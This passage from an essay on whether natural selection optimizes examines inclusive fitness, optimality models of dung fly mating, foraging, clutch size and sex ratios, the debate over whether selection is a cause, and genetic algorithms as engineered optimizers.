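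Birch traces the assumption of small differences to Fisher, who compared a mutation to a random turn of a microscope's focusing knob. A tiny turn has an even chance of improving the focus, while a large one will probably overshoot. Motoo Kimura later objected that mutations with tiny benefits usually die out by chance, and Allen Orr showed that the first steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought. The assumption should therefore be more accurate late in an adaptation's evolution than early. Levin and Grafen think that biologists mostly study populations near equilibrium, where the assumption is reasonable. They expect it to be less reliable after a recent change in the environment, and perhaps in bacteria, where a single gene may switch a whole behaviour on or off.

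Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions raised a different objection in 2019. As they read Hamilton, inclusive fitness leaves out all offspring that an organism owes to the help of others. A termite queen can't breed without workers, so her inclusive fitness would be zero, and selection could never favour becoming a queen. They proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an organism's own offspring and adds its effects on relatives.

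Wild and West answer that Hamilton's definition leaves out only unusual help. Every queen has workers, so their help stays in the calculation. If a queen with 100 offspring changed places with a worker related to her by one half, she would lose 100 offspring and gain the equivalent of 50. Being the queen is therefore better, as one would expect.

They also show that the folk measure counts some offspring twice. Suppose that carriers of a helping allele each give up one offspring so that their full siblings have 1.5 more in total. Half of those siblings carry the allele too, so each carrier also gains an average of 0.75 offspring from its siblings' help.

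| | Given up | Received from siblings | Given to siblings, × ½ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk inclusive fitness | −1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Inclusive fitness | −1 | not counted | +0.75 | −0.25 |

The allele declines, as inclusive fitness predicts. Fromhage and Jennions knew about the double counting, and they correct for it by comparing an animal's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that animal alone had not helped. The 0.75 received from siblings is the same either way, so it cancels and leaves −0.25. In examples like this one, the dispute is therefore about how to count the effects of helping, and inclusive fitness gives the answer in fewer steps. However, nobody has shown that the correction always agrees with inclusive fitness, and Wild and West note that a full comparison is difficult because the folk measure has no formal definition.

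None of this shows that organisms maximize inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen say that researchers take maximization as a working hypothesis when they test ideas about social behaviour, and that they usually can't test the hypothesis itself because they lack the necessary genetic information. The field's successes therefore support methodological adaptationism more directly than empirical adaptationism.

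Birch uses inclusive fitness more modestly, as the standard for what counts as an improvement. Selection might first make an animal better at feeding itself, then make it share food with relatives, and then reduce how many offspring it loses by sharing. The second change leaves the animal with fewer offspring of its own, and the other two needn't benefit its relatives, but all three raise its inclusive fitness. We can call each change an improvement without assuming that selection will reach the best feasible design, or even that such sequences are common.

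### Optimality trait by trait

Birch suspects that no theorem will ever guarantee optimal organisms in general, and he suggests that biologists look for conditional principles instead. Population geneticists argue that selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, so we should seldom expect to find it maximized. Birch starts instead from the traits that appear close to optimal, and suggests that the special conditions may have roughly held while those traits evolved. A biologist would specify the problem that an organism seems to have solved, work out which mating systems, mutation rates and social arrangements would let selection solve it, and then look for evidence that the organism's ancestors met those conditions.

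If an insect queen mates with only one male, her daughters are on average as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own offspring, so even a small advantage in raising siblings can favour becoming a worker. William Hughes and colleagues reported in 2008 that ancestral queens had mated with a single male in all eight lineages they examined in which bees, wasps or ants had evolved worker castes. This is evidence that one condition under which selection could have produced workers was met, but it doesn't show that workers behave optimally.

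The approach requires measuring how close a trait comes to the best feasible alternative, and examining the trait's history without relying on that measurement. The argument is circular if the only evidence that conditions were favourable is that the trait looks optimal, and the main reason for thinking it optimal is that selection should have made it so.

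## How well do optimality models predict what organisms do?

To measure how close a trait comes to the best feasible alternative, a biologist first has to identify that alternative. An optimality model predicts it from assumptions about options, currency and constraints. The options are the things the animal could do, and the currency is the quantity that the best option maximizes. The currency is seldom fitness itself, which is hard to study directly. Foraging models usually use energy intake instead, assuming that the animal with the highest intake is also the fittest, other things being equal (Illius et al., 2002, *Evolution of the control of food intake*). The constraints are facts that the model takes as given, such as travel time between patches of food.

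### How long should a dung fly mate?

Male yellow dung flies gather around fresh cattle dung, where females come to lay their eggs. A male mates with a female, guards her while she lays, and then searches for another. Nearly all females arrive with sperm from earlier matings, but the latest male's sperm displaces much of it. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, recalls measuring this in the 1960s by irradiating some males so that the eggs they fertilized would not hatch. He could then tell which of a female's two mates had fertilized each egg. The last male fertilized over 80% of the remaining eggs on average, and more if he mated for longer.

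In the model, the options are different durations of mating, and the currency is eggs fertilized per minute over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. One constraint is that the benefit of mating for longer diminishes. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, describe the share of eggs that a male fertilizes in $t$ minutes as

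$$G(t) = 1 - e^{-ct}$$

and report that $ct$ is about 2.2 at the durations males actually choose, which gives a share of 89%. Since the average mating lasts about 36 minutes, $c$ is roughly 0.061 per minute. The other constraint is the time cost of each new female. Parker's field data put searching and guarding at about 156 minutes, so the male does best by maximizing $G(t)/(156+t)$.

| Minutes of mating | Share of eggs fertilized | Average gain per minute of the whole cycle | Gain from one more minute of mating |
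|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 0.28% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 71% | 0.40% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 84% | 0.45% | 1.0% |
| 36 | 89% | 0.463% | 0.68% |
| 42 | 92% | 0.466% | 0.47% |
| 60 | 97% | 0.45% | 0.16% |

The male should stay as long as another minute of mating adds more than the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. At about 42 minutes the two are equal, and he should leave. This is an application of the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976 for animals that feed in patches. Under the theorem, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the habitat. The theorem also predicts that the best stay is shorter when travel takes less time. If searching and guarding, which correspond to travel here, took half as long, the male's average rate of gain would be higher and the best mating duration would fall to about 34 minutes.

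*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the same figures, a prediction of 42 minutes and an observed average of about 36. The flies stop about 14% earlier than predicted, but the curve is so flat near its peak that a male who stops at 36 minutes loses less than 1% of his fertilization rate. Selection on those last six minutes would be weak, and a small error in the assumed costs would be enough to explain the gap.

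One roughly correct prediction could be luck, so the model's other predictions matter too. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and guard a female, so the model correctly predicts that they mate for longer. Males also mate for longer with larger females, which carry more eggs, and the slope of that relationship matches the prediction. The best duration with virgins, whose eggs a male can fertilize quickly, would be only about 11 minutes, but males stay as long as usual, apparently because they can't tell virgins from other females. This mistake matters little, because only about 3% of the females that arrive at the dung are virgins.

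### Prey, clutches and sex ratios

In 1977 John Krebs and colleagues tested a model of diet on five captive great tits. Large and small pieces of mealworm passed each bird on a conveyor belt, and the experimenters controlled how often each kind appeared. According to the model, a bird should ignore a small piece if it could gain more energy in the same time by looking for a large one. Suppose a large piece provides 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, and a small one provides 4 units and takes 4 seconds. If the bird finds a large piece after every $S$ seconds of searching, eating only large pieces yields $10/(S+5)$ units per second. A small piece yields 1 unit per second while the bird eats it, so the bird should ignore small pieces whenever $S$ is below 5, however common they are.

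The birds largely behaved as predicted. They took both kinds when large pieces were scarce and mostly ignored the small ones when large pieces were common, even after the experimenters made small ones more plentiful. However, the model predicts a sudden switch from taking every small piece to taking none, whereas the birds changed gradually and never stopped taking small pieces altogether.

Models of clutch size have done worse. David Lack proposed in 1947 that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. In Wytham Wood near Oxford, Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins found that great tits laid 8.5 eggs on average, although clutches of 12 would have produced the most survivors. In experiments on many other species, parents given extra chicks could usually raise more young than the number of eggs they had laid.

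Biologists have proposed several explanations. Boyce and Perrins argued that large clutches do especially badly in poor years, so a smaller clutch leaves more descendants over many years. Pairs may also differ in how many chicks they can feed. When Richard Pettifor and colleagues moved great tit chicks between nests, their results suggested that pairs did best with about the number they had laid. The most popular explanation is that raising more young shortens the parents' lives. Among parent kestrels later found dead in a Dutch study, 60% of those given two extra chicks had died by the end of the first winter, compared with 29% of those with normal or reduced broods.

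Recent evidence suggests that the kestrels are not typical. In a meta-analysis of 30 bird species, Lucy Winder, Mirre Simons and Terry Burke found that raising extra chicks increased parents' mortality only modestly. They calculated that this added mortality would limit reproduction only in species that already lay many eggs, and only at clutch sizes far above the species' average. Lack's model therefore still needs a correction, but the most popular one, parental mortality, probably doesn't work for most birds.

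Sex ratios are a better subject for precise tests, because theory gives exact values and biologists can count sons and daughters. In many parasitic wasps, brothers compete with each other to mate where they hatch, so a mother who is alone there gains little from extra sons. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that if $n$ mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place and their offspring mate only there, the evolutionarily stable share of sons is

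$$r^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 37.5% for four, and close to half for a large number. Inbreeding lowers these figures slightly in wasps. Fig wasp mothers usually die inside the fig where they lay, so a researcher can open the fig and count them. Allen Herre did this in Panama and found that the share of sons rises with the number of mothers, as predicted. He also found that a species' sex ratios were closer to the prediction in the situations it met most often. We would expect this if selection had shaped the response, since selection can only improve a response to situations that the wasps' ancestors encountered.

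Judgments of how well an optimality model predicts behavior depend heavily on the standard of success. John Werren's 1980 data on *Nasonia*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, are an example. If a second female adds only a few eggs to a pupa, she should produce mostly sons, because they can mate with the first female's many daughters. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober 1994) collected three verdicts on how well Werren's wasps met the predictions. One book reported "incredible precision", another a close fit, and a third author "a great deal of scatter". None had said beforehand what would count as a poor fit. Even a statistical test can mislead. Hamilton's formula predicts that a lone mother will produce no sons, and since real mothers produce some, a standard test would reject the model with infinite confidence, even though a mother obviously needs a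 few sons to fertilize her daughters.

### What the reviews found

Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of the diet model in 2001. The model generally worked well for animals that eat immobile food, such as seeds, nectar or clams, but often failed for predators of mobile prey. They argued that a predator's diet depends much more on which prey move around and which escape than on which ones the predator chooses to attack. The failures therefore mainly show that the model leaves out the prey's behaviour, and are only weak evidence that the predators choose badly.

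The marginal value theorem has a more troubling record, because its errors are mostly in one direction. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, examined 26 studies that compared the time animals spent in a patch with an exact prediction. The animals matched the prediction in only three studies. They mostly stayed too long in 19, mostly left too early in two, and erred about equally in both directions in the other two. The dung fly, the theorem's best-known success, was the subject of one of the two studies in which animals left too early. If errors in both directions were equally likely and the studies were independent, the chance of so many cases of staying too long would be about 1 in 9,000. Seven further studies found behaviour that couldn't have fitted the theorem exactly, but the direction of the error was unclear.

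Nonacs concludes that the theorem leaves out two important factors, the need to avoid predators and the effect of hunger on what an animal needs. In his simulations, moving to a new patch carries a 5% risk of death. The new patch may also hide a predator, and the risk of meeting it falls from 10% in the first time step to below 2% by the tenth, because a patch that has been quiet for a while is probably safe. An animal with enough energy in reserve therefore does better to stay where it is, even if food is running low. Consistent with this, captive blue jays overstayed even more if they had been fed beforehand. But many of the animals in the review were in laboratories without predators, so the explanation works only if they kept habits suited to more dangerous places.

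Other studies in the review suggest that animals don't calculate averages. Starlings and pigeons stayed longer in a patch if their last journey had been long, although according to the theorem only the average journey should matter. A simple rule like this may work well enough in the wild. If so, selection has shaped the rule, and we should expect it to fail in some situations that experimenters invent.

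### Repairing a misfit

Modellers can explain away almost any mismatch with the data by changing a model's currency or constraints. Some critics reject the whole approach, including Pierce and Ollason in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (1987).

As with the bluebird experiments, repairing a model is reasonable if biologists can test the repair separately. The dung fly model originally predicted that very small males would mate for much longer than they do. It assumed that a male's sperm go straight into the female's storage organs and push out his rivals' sperm. Studies of tissue sections and labelled sperm then showed that the sperm first enter another chamber, and that the female's movements carry them into storage. With this correction, the model came close to the observed durations for males of every size. The correction was well supported because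 the anatomical evidence didn't depend on how long the flies mate.

A new currency can be tested too. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* assumes that a male maximizes his success over a whole day and has limited sperm reserves. It predicts that larger males will mate for longer, but observers have found that smaller males do, so this version looks less promising.

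Some repairs to optimality models are harder to evaluate. Dung flies also mate away from dung, and experimental matings without dung last about 10% longer. Theory predicts shorter matings there if all males search in both places, because the female will probably mate again before laying. But if some males specialize in searching away from dung, their longer search times could make longer matings worthwhile. The experimental result agrees with the second version, but it is only weak evidence until someone finds out independently where individual males search.

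In 1992, David Ward proposed satisficing, the idea that an animal settles for an option that is good enough, as an alternative to optimal foraging. Nonacs and Dill replied that satisficing is either trivial or a special case of optimal foraging, and that it makes no falsifiable predictions. This criticism is fair if nobody specifies in advance what counts as good enough. But optimality models also have to define in advance what counts as failure.

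### Can biologists test optimality itself?

Orzack and Sober tried to define adaptationism. They count a claim about a trait as adaptationist only if it says that selection alone is enough to explain the trait and that the trait is locally optimal. The claim that selection was an important cause of the trait is weaker and doesn't qualify. To support the adaptationist claim, a model's quantitative predictions must match the data within statistical error, and individuals must not differ significantly in how well they fit the model.

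If a model predicts 25% sons and every wasp produces 35%, the model has correctly predicted a bias towards daughters. That is evidence that selection was important, but the wasps are not at the model's optimum. If half of the wasps always produce 15% sons and the other half always produce 35%, the average matches the prediction but no individual does. Orzack and Sober complain that most published tests check only the direction of an effect or compare only averages.

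They could find only two sets of studies with the right kind of data. One was about digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. A female makes this choice about a dozen times in her six weeks of adult life. In New Hampshire, the mixture of digging and entering matched the evolutionarily stable mixture predicted by the model, and individuals didn't differ significantly from each other, so the behaviour passed both parts of the test. The same model failed in a Michigan population. The other set was about sex ratios in *Nasonia*. Strains differed in how well they fitted the model, and these differences were inherited, which counted against optimality.

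Orzack and Sober proposed that biologists run 40 or 50 such tests on different traits. If, say, 45 of 50 traits turned out to be locally optimal, adaptationism would be correct. They thought the tests might take about ten years. But Zhang (2022) says in *Empirical adaptationism revisited* that nobody had yet done them, and thinks the plan can't work.

One difficulty is deciding how far back in time the explanation should go. Suppose the fittest of three variants dies out by chance and selection then spreads the second fittest. Selection alone explains everything that happened after the loss, but not why the population lacks the fittest variant. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment first published in 1996, call both Orzack and Sober's hypothesis and their test seriously flawed. They suggest starting the explanation when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang accepts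 this for a single trait but points out that the periods would then differ greatly between traits. The ability to use citrate in Lenski's *E. coli* would require going back less than two decades, while the deep-sea vision of the coelacanth, a fish, would require about 200 million years, so it is unclear why each should count as one success.

The sample is a bigger problem. We can generalize from a figure such as 45 out of 50 only if the 50 traits are representative, and there is no agreed list of traits to draw from. Zhang objects that if biologists used the traits they have already studied, the result would mostly reflect which questions they found interesting. Someone studying good design will tend to choose traits that look well designed. Wong and colleagues note that some aerodynamically important features of wings don't seem to match any particular optimum, and such features are less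 likely to become textbook examples.

These objections are convincing against counting successes, but they are much weaker against the test of a single trait. They also don't make optimality models useless. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom use a model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. More often, they claim only that the model accurately represents selection's role, which can be true even if genetics or drift also affected the outcome.

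### What a good fit leaves open

Even a precise fit doesn't show that selection produced a trait if another explanation fits equally well. Orzack and Sober mention models of neutral change that make the same predictions as a model with selection. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes David Baum and Michael Donoghue's approach to this problem, which is to compare how likely the trait would be to evolve with and without selection for the proposed function. By that standard, Herre's pattern across species is better evidence for selection than a single average that matches the prediction, since there is no obvious reason why chance would make wasps more accurate in familiar situations.

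A good fit also doesn't show how the population came to have the trait, which may have evolved in an ancestral species or a different environment. Of Birch's four claims, a good fit supports MAX-C for one trait, among the options the modeller considered. It doesn't show that populations reliably move towards such optima (MAX-D), and it isn't evidence about mean fitness.

The dung flies illustrate the last point. A female can fertilize at least four clutches with the sperm she already has, so her eggs don't depend on the new male's 36 minutes of mating. Other males would otherwise have fertilized most of the eggs he gains. His behaviour may be close to the best available to him, but if every male mated for half as long, the population would have about as many fertilized eggs as before.

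## Is natural selection a cause or a statistical summary?

Biologists who explain a dung fly's mating time by natural selection assume that selection is a cause. Since 2002, a group of philosophers called statisticalists have denied this. In their view, selection summarizes many births and deaths, much as a death rate summarizes deaths, and causes none of them. Their opponents are called causalists. If the statisticalists are right, selection is not a process that optimizes, even where mean fitness rises or organisms end up well designed.

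Two savings accounts illustrate the worry. Each holds £100, and one pays 10% interest while the other pays nothing, so the average return is 5%. After a year the first account holds £110, and the average return on the combined balance is 5.24%, exactly the increase given by Fisher's theorem. The rise follows from the arithmetic of two accounts growing at different rates, and nobody would say that a process in the bank is optimizing the average return.

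### From individual lives to averages

Mohan Matthen and André Ariew began the dispute with a paper in 2002, and Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew published another in the same year. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen restated the position in 2017. The argument is roughly this:

1. Individual organisms survive, breed and die because of causes such as food, predators and disease.
2. The fitness of a trait is an average over the individuals that have it.
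3. Given the fitness of each trait and the rules of inheritance, the expected change in the population follows mathematically.
4. An average is not a further cause in addition to the events it averages.
5. Selection, which consists of differences in the fitness of traits, therefore explains and predicts changes in populations without causing them.

In the flask of bacteria, the antibiotic kills cells one at a time, and the two survival rates are enough to calculate how A's share will rise. Selection does not seem to be a further cause of that rise.

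Causalists accept the first premise and mostly attack the fourth. The temperature of a gas also depends on an average over its molecules, yet we say a rise in temperature made a sealed can burst. A statisticalist can reply that the molecules burst the can, but by that standard very little outside fundamental physics would be a cause.

It also matters whether the average in the second premise is of actual or expected offspring. If fitness were the actual number of offspring, "the fitter type left more offspring" would be true by definition, and fitness couldn't cause anything. In the late 1970s Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this problem with the propensity interpretation, which treats fitness as an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a forthcoming defence of causalism, gives the example of a wildebeest with a 30% chance of no offspring,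 20% of one, 30% of two and 20% of three. Its fitness is its expected number of offspring, 1.4, however many it actually has. A tendency exists before its results do, so it could at least be their cause.

### Dividing the population

In *The Pomp of Superfluous Causes* (2007), Walsh argued that we can attribute a change to selection or to drift only relative to a particular statistical description of the population. Suppose a meadow contains 100 plants of type A and 100 of type B. Wind happened to carry most of the A seeds to the sunny side, so 80 A plants and 20 B plants grow there, and 20 A plants and 80 B plants grow in the shade. Each plant leaves three offspring in the sun and one in the shade. Over the whole meadow, A plants average 2.6 offspring and B plants 1.4, and A's share rises from 50% to 65%, which looks like selection for A. But the two types do equally well on each side of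 the meadow, so A's gain looks like drift when we describe the sides separately.

Walsh concludes that causalists must either contradict themselves, by saying that the change both is and isn't due to selection, or accept that selection and drift depend on the description, in which case both lose their explanatory power.

The meadow example doesn't require that choice. If someone replaced a B plant in the sun with an A plant, the A plant would also leave three offspring, so being an A plant makes no difference. The average over the whole meadow is useful for forecasting next year's mixture but misleading about what the trait does. Marshall Abrams similarly argues in *Populations and pigeons* that different descriptions of one population can capture different causal relations. Robert Northcott's reply, *Walsh on causes and evolution* (2010), traces the difficulty to causes whose effects don't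 add up. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, and we can't say what percentage of it is due to the spark, but the spark is still a cause. Matthen and Ariew were probably right that it makes no sense to credit selection with 80% of the evolution of the eye and drift with 20%, but it doesn't follow that neither caused anything.

Walsh's later argument, in *Not a Sure Thing*, is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on one type having better surroundings. It relies on a result of the geneticist John Gillespie from the 1970s. When each individual's number of offspring varies independently, Gillespie's formula for the fitness of a type is

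$$\text{fitness} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean number of offspring, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $n$ is the size of the population.

Suppose 1,000 identical islands each have one A plant and one B plant. An A plant always produces 10 seeds. A B plant has a 60% chance of producing 20 seeds and otherwise produces none.

| | A seeds | B seeds | B's share of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
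| Each of 600 islands where B succeeds | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Each of 400 islands where B fails | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Average of the islands' shares | | | 40% |
| All islands together | 10,000 | 12,000 | 55% |

B's expected share falls from 50% to 40% on each island, so selection seems to favour A when we consider the islands separately. Across all the islands together, B's share rises from 50% to 55%, so selection seems to favour B. Gillespie's formula gives the same two results. If we count seeds in tens, A's fitness is 1 whatever the population size, while B's is 1.2 − 0.96/2, or 0.72, on a single island and almost 1.2 in the whole population of 2,000 plants.

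Walsh compares this with the Sure Thing Principle, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl applied to causes. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, the action must make that outcome more likely in the whole group, provided that it doesn't change who belongs to which subgroup. If differences in fitness caused populations to change, A's advantage on every island should make A more common overall. It doesn't, so Walsh concludes that differences in fitness don't cause populations to change.

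Jun Otsuka and colleagues replied in *Why the Causal View of Fitness Survives* that Walsh had ignored what population size means biologically in Gillespie's model. To see why this matters, suppose each island has room for only two adult plants. If the seeds stay where they fall, 40% of the next generation's adults will be B plants on average, both on a typical island and in the whole population. If the wind mixes all the seeds before they compete for the 2,000 places, about 55% will be B plants. In both cases, the islands and the whole population move in the same direction. Which type selection favours depends on where the seeds compete, which an experimenter could change by putting nets around the islands but not by drawing boundaries on a map.

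Otsuka and colleagues also accuse Walsh of confusing ordinary probabilities with the causal probabilities in Pearl's principle, which concern what would happen if someone intervened. Together, these replies convincingly rebut the claim that the reversal rules out causation, but they don't establish what kind of cause selection is.

### Forces and populations

Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) is the main source of the causal view that statisticalists attack. Sober compares selection to a force in Newtonian mechanics. Just as a body with no forces acting on it keeps its velocity, a large population with no selection, mutation or migration keeps its allele frequencies. Selection pushes them in one direction, while mutation may push them in the other.

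The comparison with forces is limited, because drift has no predictable direction and the effects of evolutionary factors often don't add up as forces do. In the earlier two-locus example, how much recombination lowered mean fitness depended on which combinations of alleles selection had favoured. But a cause doesn't have to behave like a Newtonian force. Smoking causes cancer, for example, even though nobody treats it as a vector to be added to other causes.

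Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* doesn't depend on the comparison with forces. He describes a toy in which balls fall through layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. If someone painted them red, they would still get through. A table of colours and final positions can't show that a ball's size, rather than its colour, causes it to reach the bottom.

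Roberta Millstein argued in 2006 that selection is a causal process that happens to populations. A single wolf can run fast, catch deer and raise pups, but it can't undergo selection, which requires variants that reproduce at different rates because of inherited physical differences. This explains how selection could be a cause without acting on individual wolves the way hunger and disease do. Statisticalists respond that once we have described what happened to each wolf, we can compare them, but the comparison doesn't affect the wolves.

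### Changing the number of founders

In *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, Reisman and Forber (2004) propose that one variable is a cause of another if a properly controlled change in the first systematically changes the second. They argue that both selection and drift pass this test. We could manipulate selection by removing the antibiotic from the flask. The two types of bacteria would then survive equally well, and A's share would stop rising.

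For drift, they rely on an experiment that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957. It used fruit flies that carried two versions of one chromosome, each at a frequency of 50%. The experimenters founded ten populations with 4,000 flies each and ten with 20, and kept them all in similar cages, where the small populations quickly grew. After about 18 months, the frequency of one version, called Pikes Peak, had fallen in both sets, to between 20% and 35% in the populations with many founders and between 16% and 47% in those with few. The fall in both sets is evidence of selection, and the wider range in the second set is the effect of changing the number of founders.

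Statisticalists can answer that the number of founders is just a sample size. The share of heads varies more between sets of 40 coin tosses than between sets of 8,000, and this follows from probability theory. By the formula for drift, the standard deviation in the founders' chromosome frequencies is 7.9 percentage points with 20 flies and 0.6 with 4,000. But the mathematics gives only the size of the effect, and taking fewer flies is still a physical act that changes what happens in the cages.

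The experiment is less clear as evidence that drift is a separate cause. Small groups of founders also differed by chance in their other genes, and Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky thought these differences altered how selection acted on the chromosome. The manipulation therefore changed the results partly by changing selection.

Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, accepts the manipulation test as an important step but thinks it is insufficient. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he also considers how invariant a relationship is, meaning how well it holds when other conditions change. Unlike Reisman and Forber, who place the causes of evolution in the population, Bourrat places them in individuals, but both sides accept that the manipulation had an effect.

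A cause must also be distinct from its effect. Raising every pupil's height raises the class average, but the pupils' heights don't cause the average, because the average is made up of them. Selection fails this requirement in the same way if fitness means the actual number of offspring. The expected number avoids this problem because a biologist can estimate it in advance. The manipulation argument therefore works only with something like the propensity interpretation of fitness.

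### Can averages replace causes?

Otsuka has also challenged the third premise by building causal models of the processes behind evolutionary equations. Such a model specifies, for example, that a parent's genes affect its size, that its size affects how many offspring it has, and that its genes affect its offspring's size. A standard equation then follows:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is how far the parents' average trait value, weighted by number of offspring, exceeds the population average. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the trait's variance due to additive genetic effects, and $R$ is the predicted change in the population average in the next generation.

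Suppose $S$ is 2 grams in a population of birds and the heritability of weight is one half. The equation predicts that the next generation will be 1 gram heavier. But suppose heavier birds have more chicks only because good territories make birds both heavier and more fertile, and birds don't inherit territories. Genes for weight then have no effect on the number of chicks, so the next generation will be no heavier. $S$ and the heritability can be the same in both cases, so they don't determine how the population will change.

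Statisticalists can reply that the biologist chose the wrong averages. In the second case, the covariance between the birds' genes for weight and their number of chicks would be zero, and this predicts the outcome correctly without mentioning causes. They can add that the causes in Otsuka's model affect individual birds, as the first premise allows. This is a fair defence of the claim that statistics can predict evolution, but the biologist would still need a causal model to predict what would happen if, say, conservationists gave every bird a good territory.

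### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Causalists still don't agree on how to answer Walsh. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, which *The Journal of Philosophy* has accepted, argues that fitness doesn't depend on population size and that philosophers have misunderstood Gillespie for decades.

Philosophers often illustrate the supposed disadvantage of variance by comparing a type that doubles each generation with one that multiplies by 1 or 3 with equal probability. Both average 2, but over one good and one bad generation the first type multiplies by 4 and the second by only 3. According to the paper, this comparison is unfair. Because growth multiplies across generations, we should compare types with the same geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A type that multiplies by 1 or 4 also grows fourfold over one good and one bad generation, the same as the type that doubles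 each time.

This case involves variation between generations, where all members of a type do well or badly together. On the islands, each plant does well or badly independently, so the paper holds that the ordinary average is the right measure of growth. It attributes the apparent effect of population size to dilution. On an island with 10 seeds of each type, gaining 10 B seeds would raise B's share by 17 percentage points, while losing 10 would lower it by 50. If the two outcomes are equally likely, B's expected share falls but its expected number of seeds stays the same. The paper treats this fall in expected share as noncausal.

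The arithmetic is right, but calling the effect noncausal is less convincing when an island has room for only two plants. A lucky B plant's extra seeds then compete largely with each other, so the plant benefits less from its good luck. Otsuka and colleagues' reply handles this case better because it gives population size a biological meaning instead of removing it from fitness. The two replies reject Walsh's conclusion for reasons that are hard to combine.

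Some of the remaining dispute is about the word "cause". Walsh wrote in 2007 that the only apparent difference between his view and population-level causalism was that causalists called the statistical quantities causes. Frank (2026) reports that later work connects one of these quantities, Fisher's average effect, to the formal theory of interventions. On this reading, the average effect measures what would happen on average if someone substituted one allele for another at random. This doesn't settle the earlier dispute over whether selection causes Fisher's partial change.

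### Which kinds of optimizing need a cause?

Birch's four claims are about where populations settle and which way they move, so a reliable trend is enough to make them true. Falling mean fitness in a population of cooperators would count just as much against MAX-B if selection were only a statistical summary. The mathematical idea of a score that rises at every step also requires only a trend, which is why the savings accounts satisfy it.

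Yudkowsky's count of bits doesn't require selection to be a cause if the baseline is a list of possible outcomes. If the baseline is what would have happened without differences in fitness, the count includes a claim that those differences changed the outcome, which is what Reisman and Forber mean by a cause. Flint's definition depends on what would happen after a disturbance, so it requires causes somewhere in the population, but the causes of individual births and deaths are enough. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires something that carries out a search, which a summary can't do.

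The need for causes is clearest in explanations of design. Green balls reliably reach the bottom of Sober's toy, but their colour doesn't help them get there. A biologist who says that dung flies mate for about 36 minutes because this lets them fertilize more eggs is claiming that the duration itself affected the flies' reproduction. Statisticalists can accept that claim, because the effect arises in the lives of individual flies. They deny only that selection is a further cause at the population level.

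## How does selection compare with the algorithms engineers use to optimize?

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have written programs that copy, alter and discard candidate solutions in imitation of natural selection. These programs search, whether or not natural selection does, and their designers can state exactly which score should rise. If such a program optimizes well only after engineers add certain features, we can check whether natural selection has those features too.

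### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The best-known programs of this kind are genetic algorithms, which John Holland described in a 1975 book. Suppose the candidates are binary strings of four digits, each representing a number from 0 to 15, and the score is the square of the number. The best string is 1111, or 15, with a score of 225. A genetic algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate a population of strings at random.
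2. Calculate the score of each string.
3. Draw parents at random, giving each string a chance proportional to its score.
4. Pair the parents, cut both strings of each pair at the same place and swap the ends. This is crossover, the counterpart of recombination.
5. Flip an occasional digit, which is the counterpart of mutation.
6. Replace the old population with the offspring and return to step 2.

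The first three steps might turn out like this:

| String | Number | Score | Chance at each draw | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 12 | 144 | 53% | 2 |
| 1001 | 9 | 81 | 30% | 1 |
| 0110 | 6 | 36 | 13% | 1 |
| 0011 | 3 | 9 | 3% | 0 |

If 1100 pairs with 1001 and both strings break in the middle, the offspring are 1101 and 1000. The other copy of 1100 pairs with 0110 and produces 1110 and 0100. Then a mutation changes 1000 to 1010. The new population represents the numbers 13, 10, 14 and 4, and the average score has risen from 67.5 to 120.25.

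The engineer chose the squaring rule before the first string existed. The program uses the rule to set how many offspring each string has, whereas nothing in the flask calculates a score for the bacteria. The rule gives 1100 the same score whichever other strings are present. A genetic algorithm therefore starts with a fixed objective function, which the mathematical definition of optimization requires and natural selection often lacks.

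### Why De Jong said they aren't optimizers

In *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, the computer scientist Kenneth De Jong (1992) argued that even a fixed score doesn't make the basic algorithm an optimizer. In the example above, the best parent, 1100, is missing from the next generation. Two of its offspring score higher, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. The best string ever found can disappear from the population for a long time, and drift can remove a needed digit from a small population.

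De Jong ran the algorithm on the same squaring problem with longer strings. The population moved quickly to the high end of the range, but it never became uniform. After several hundred generations, mutation and crossover were introducing variety as fast as selection removed it.

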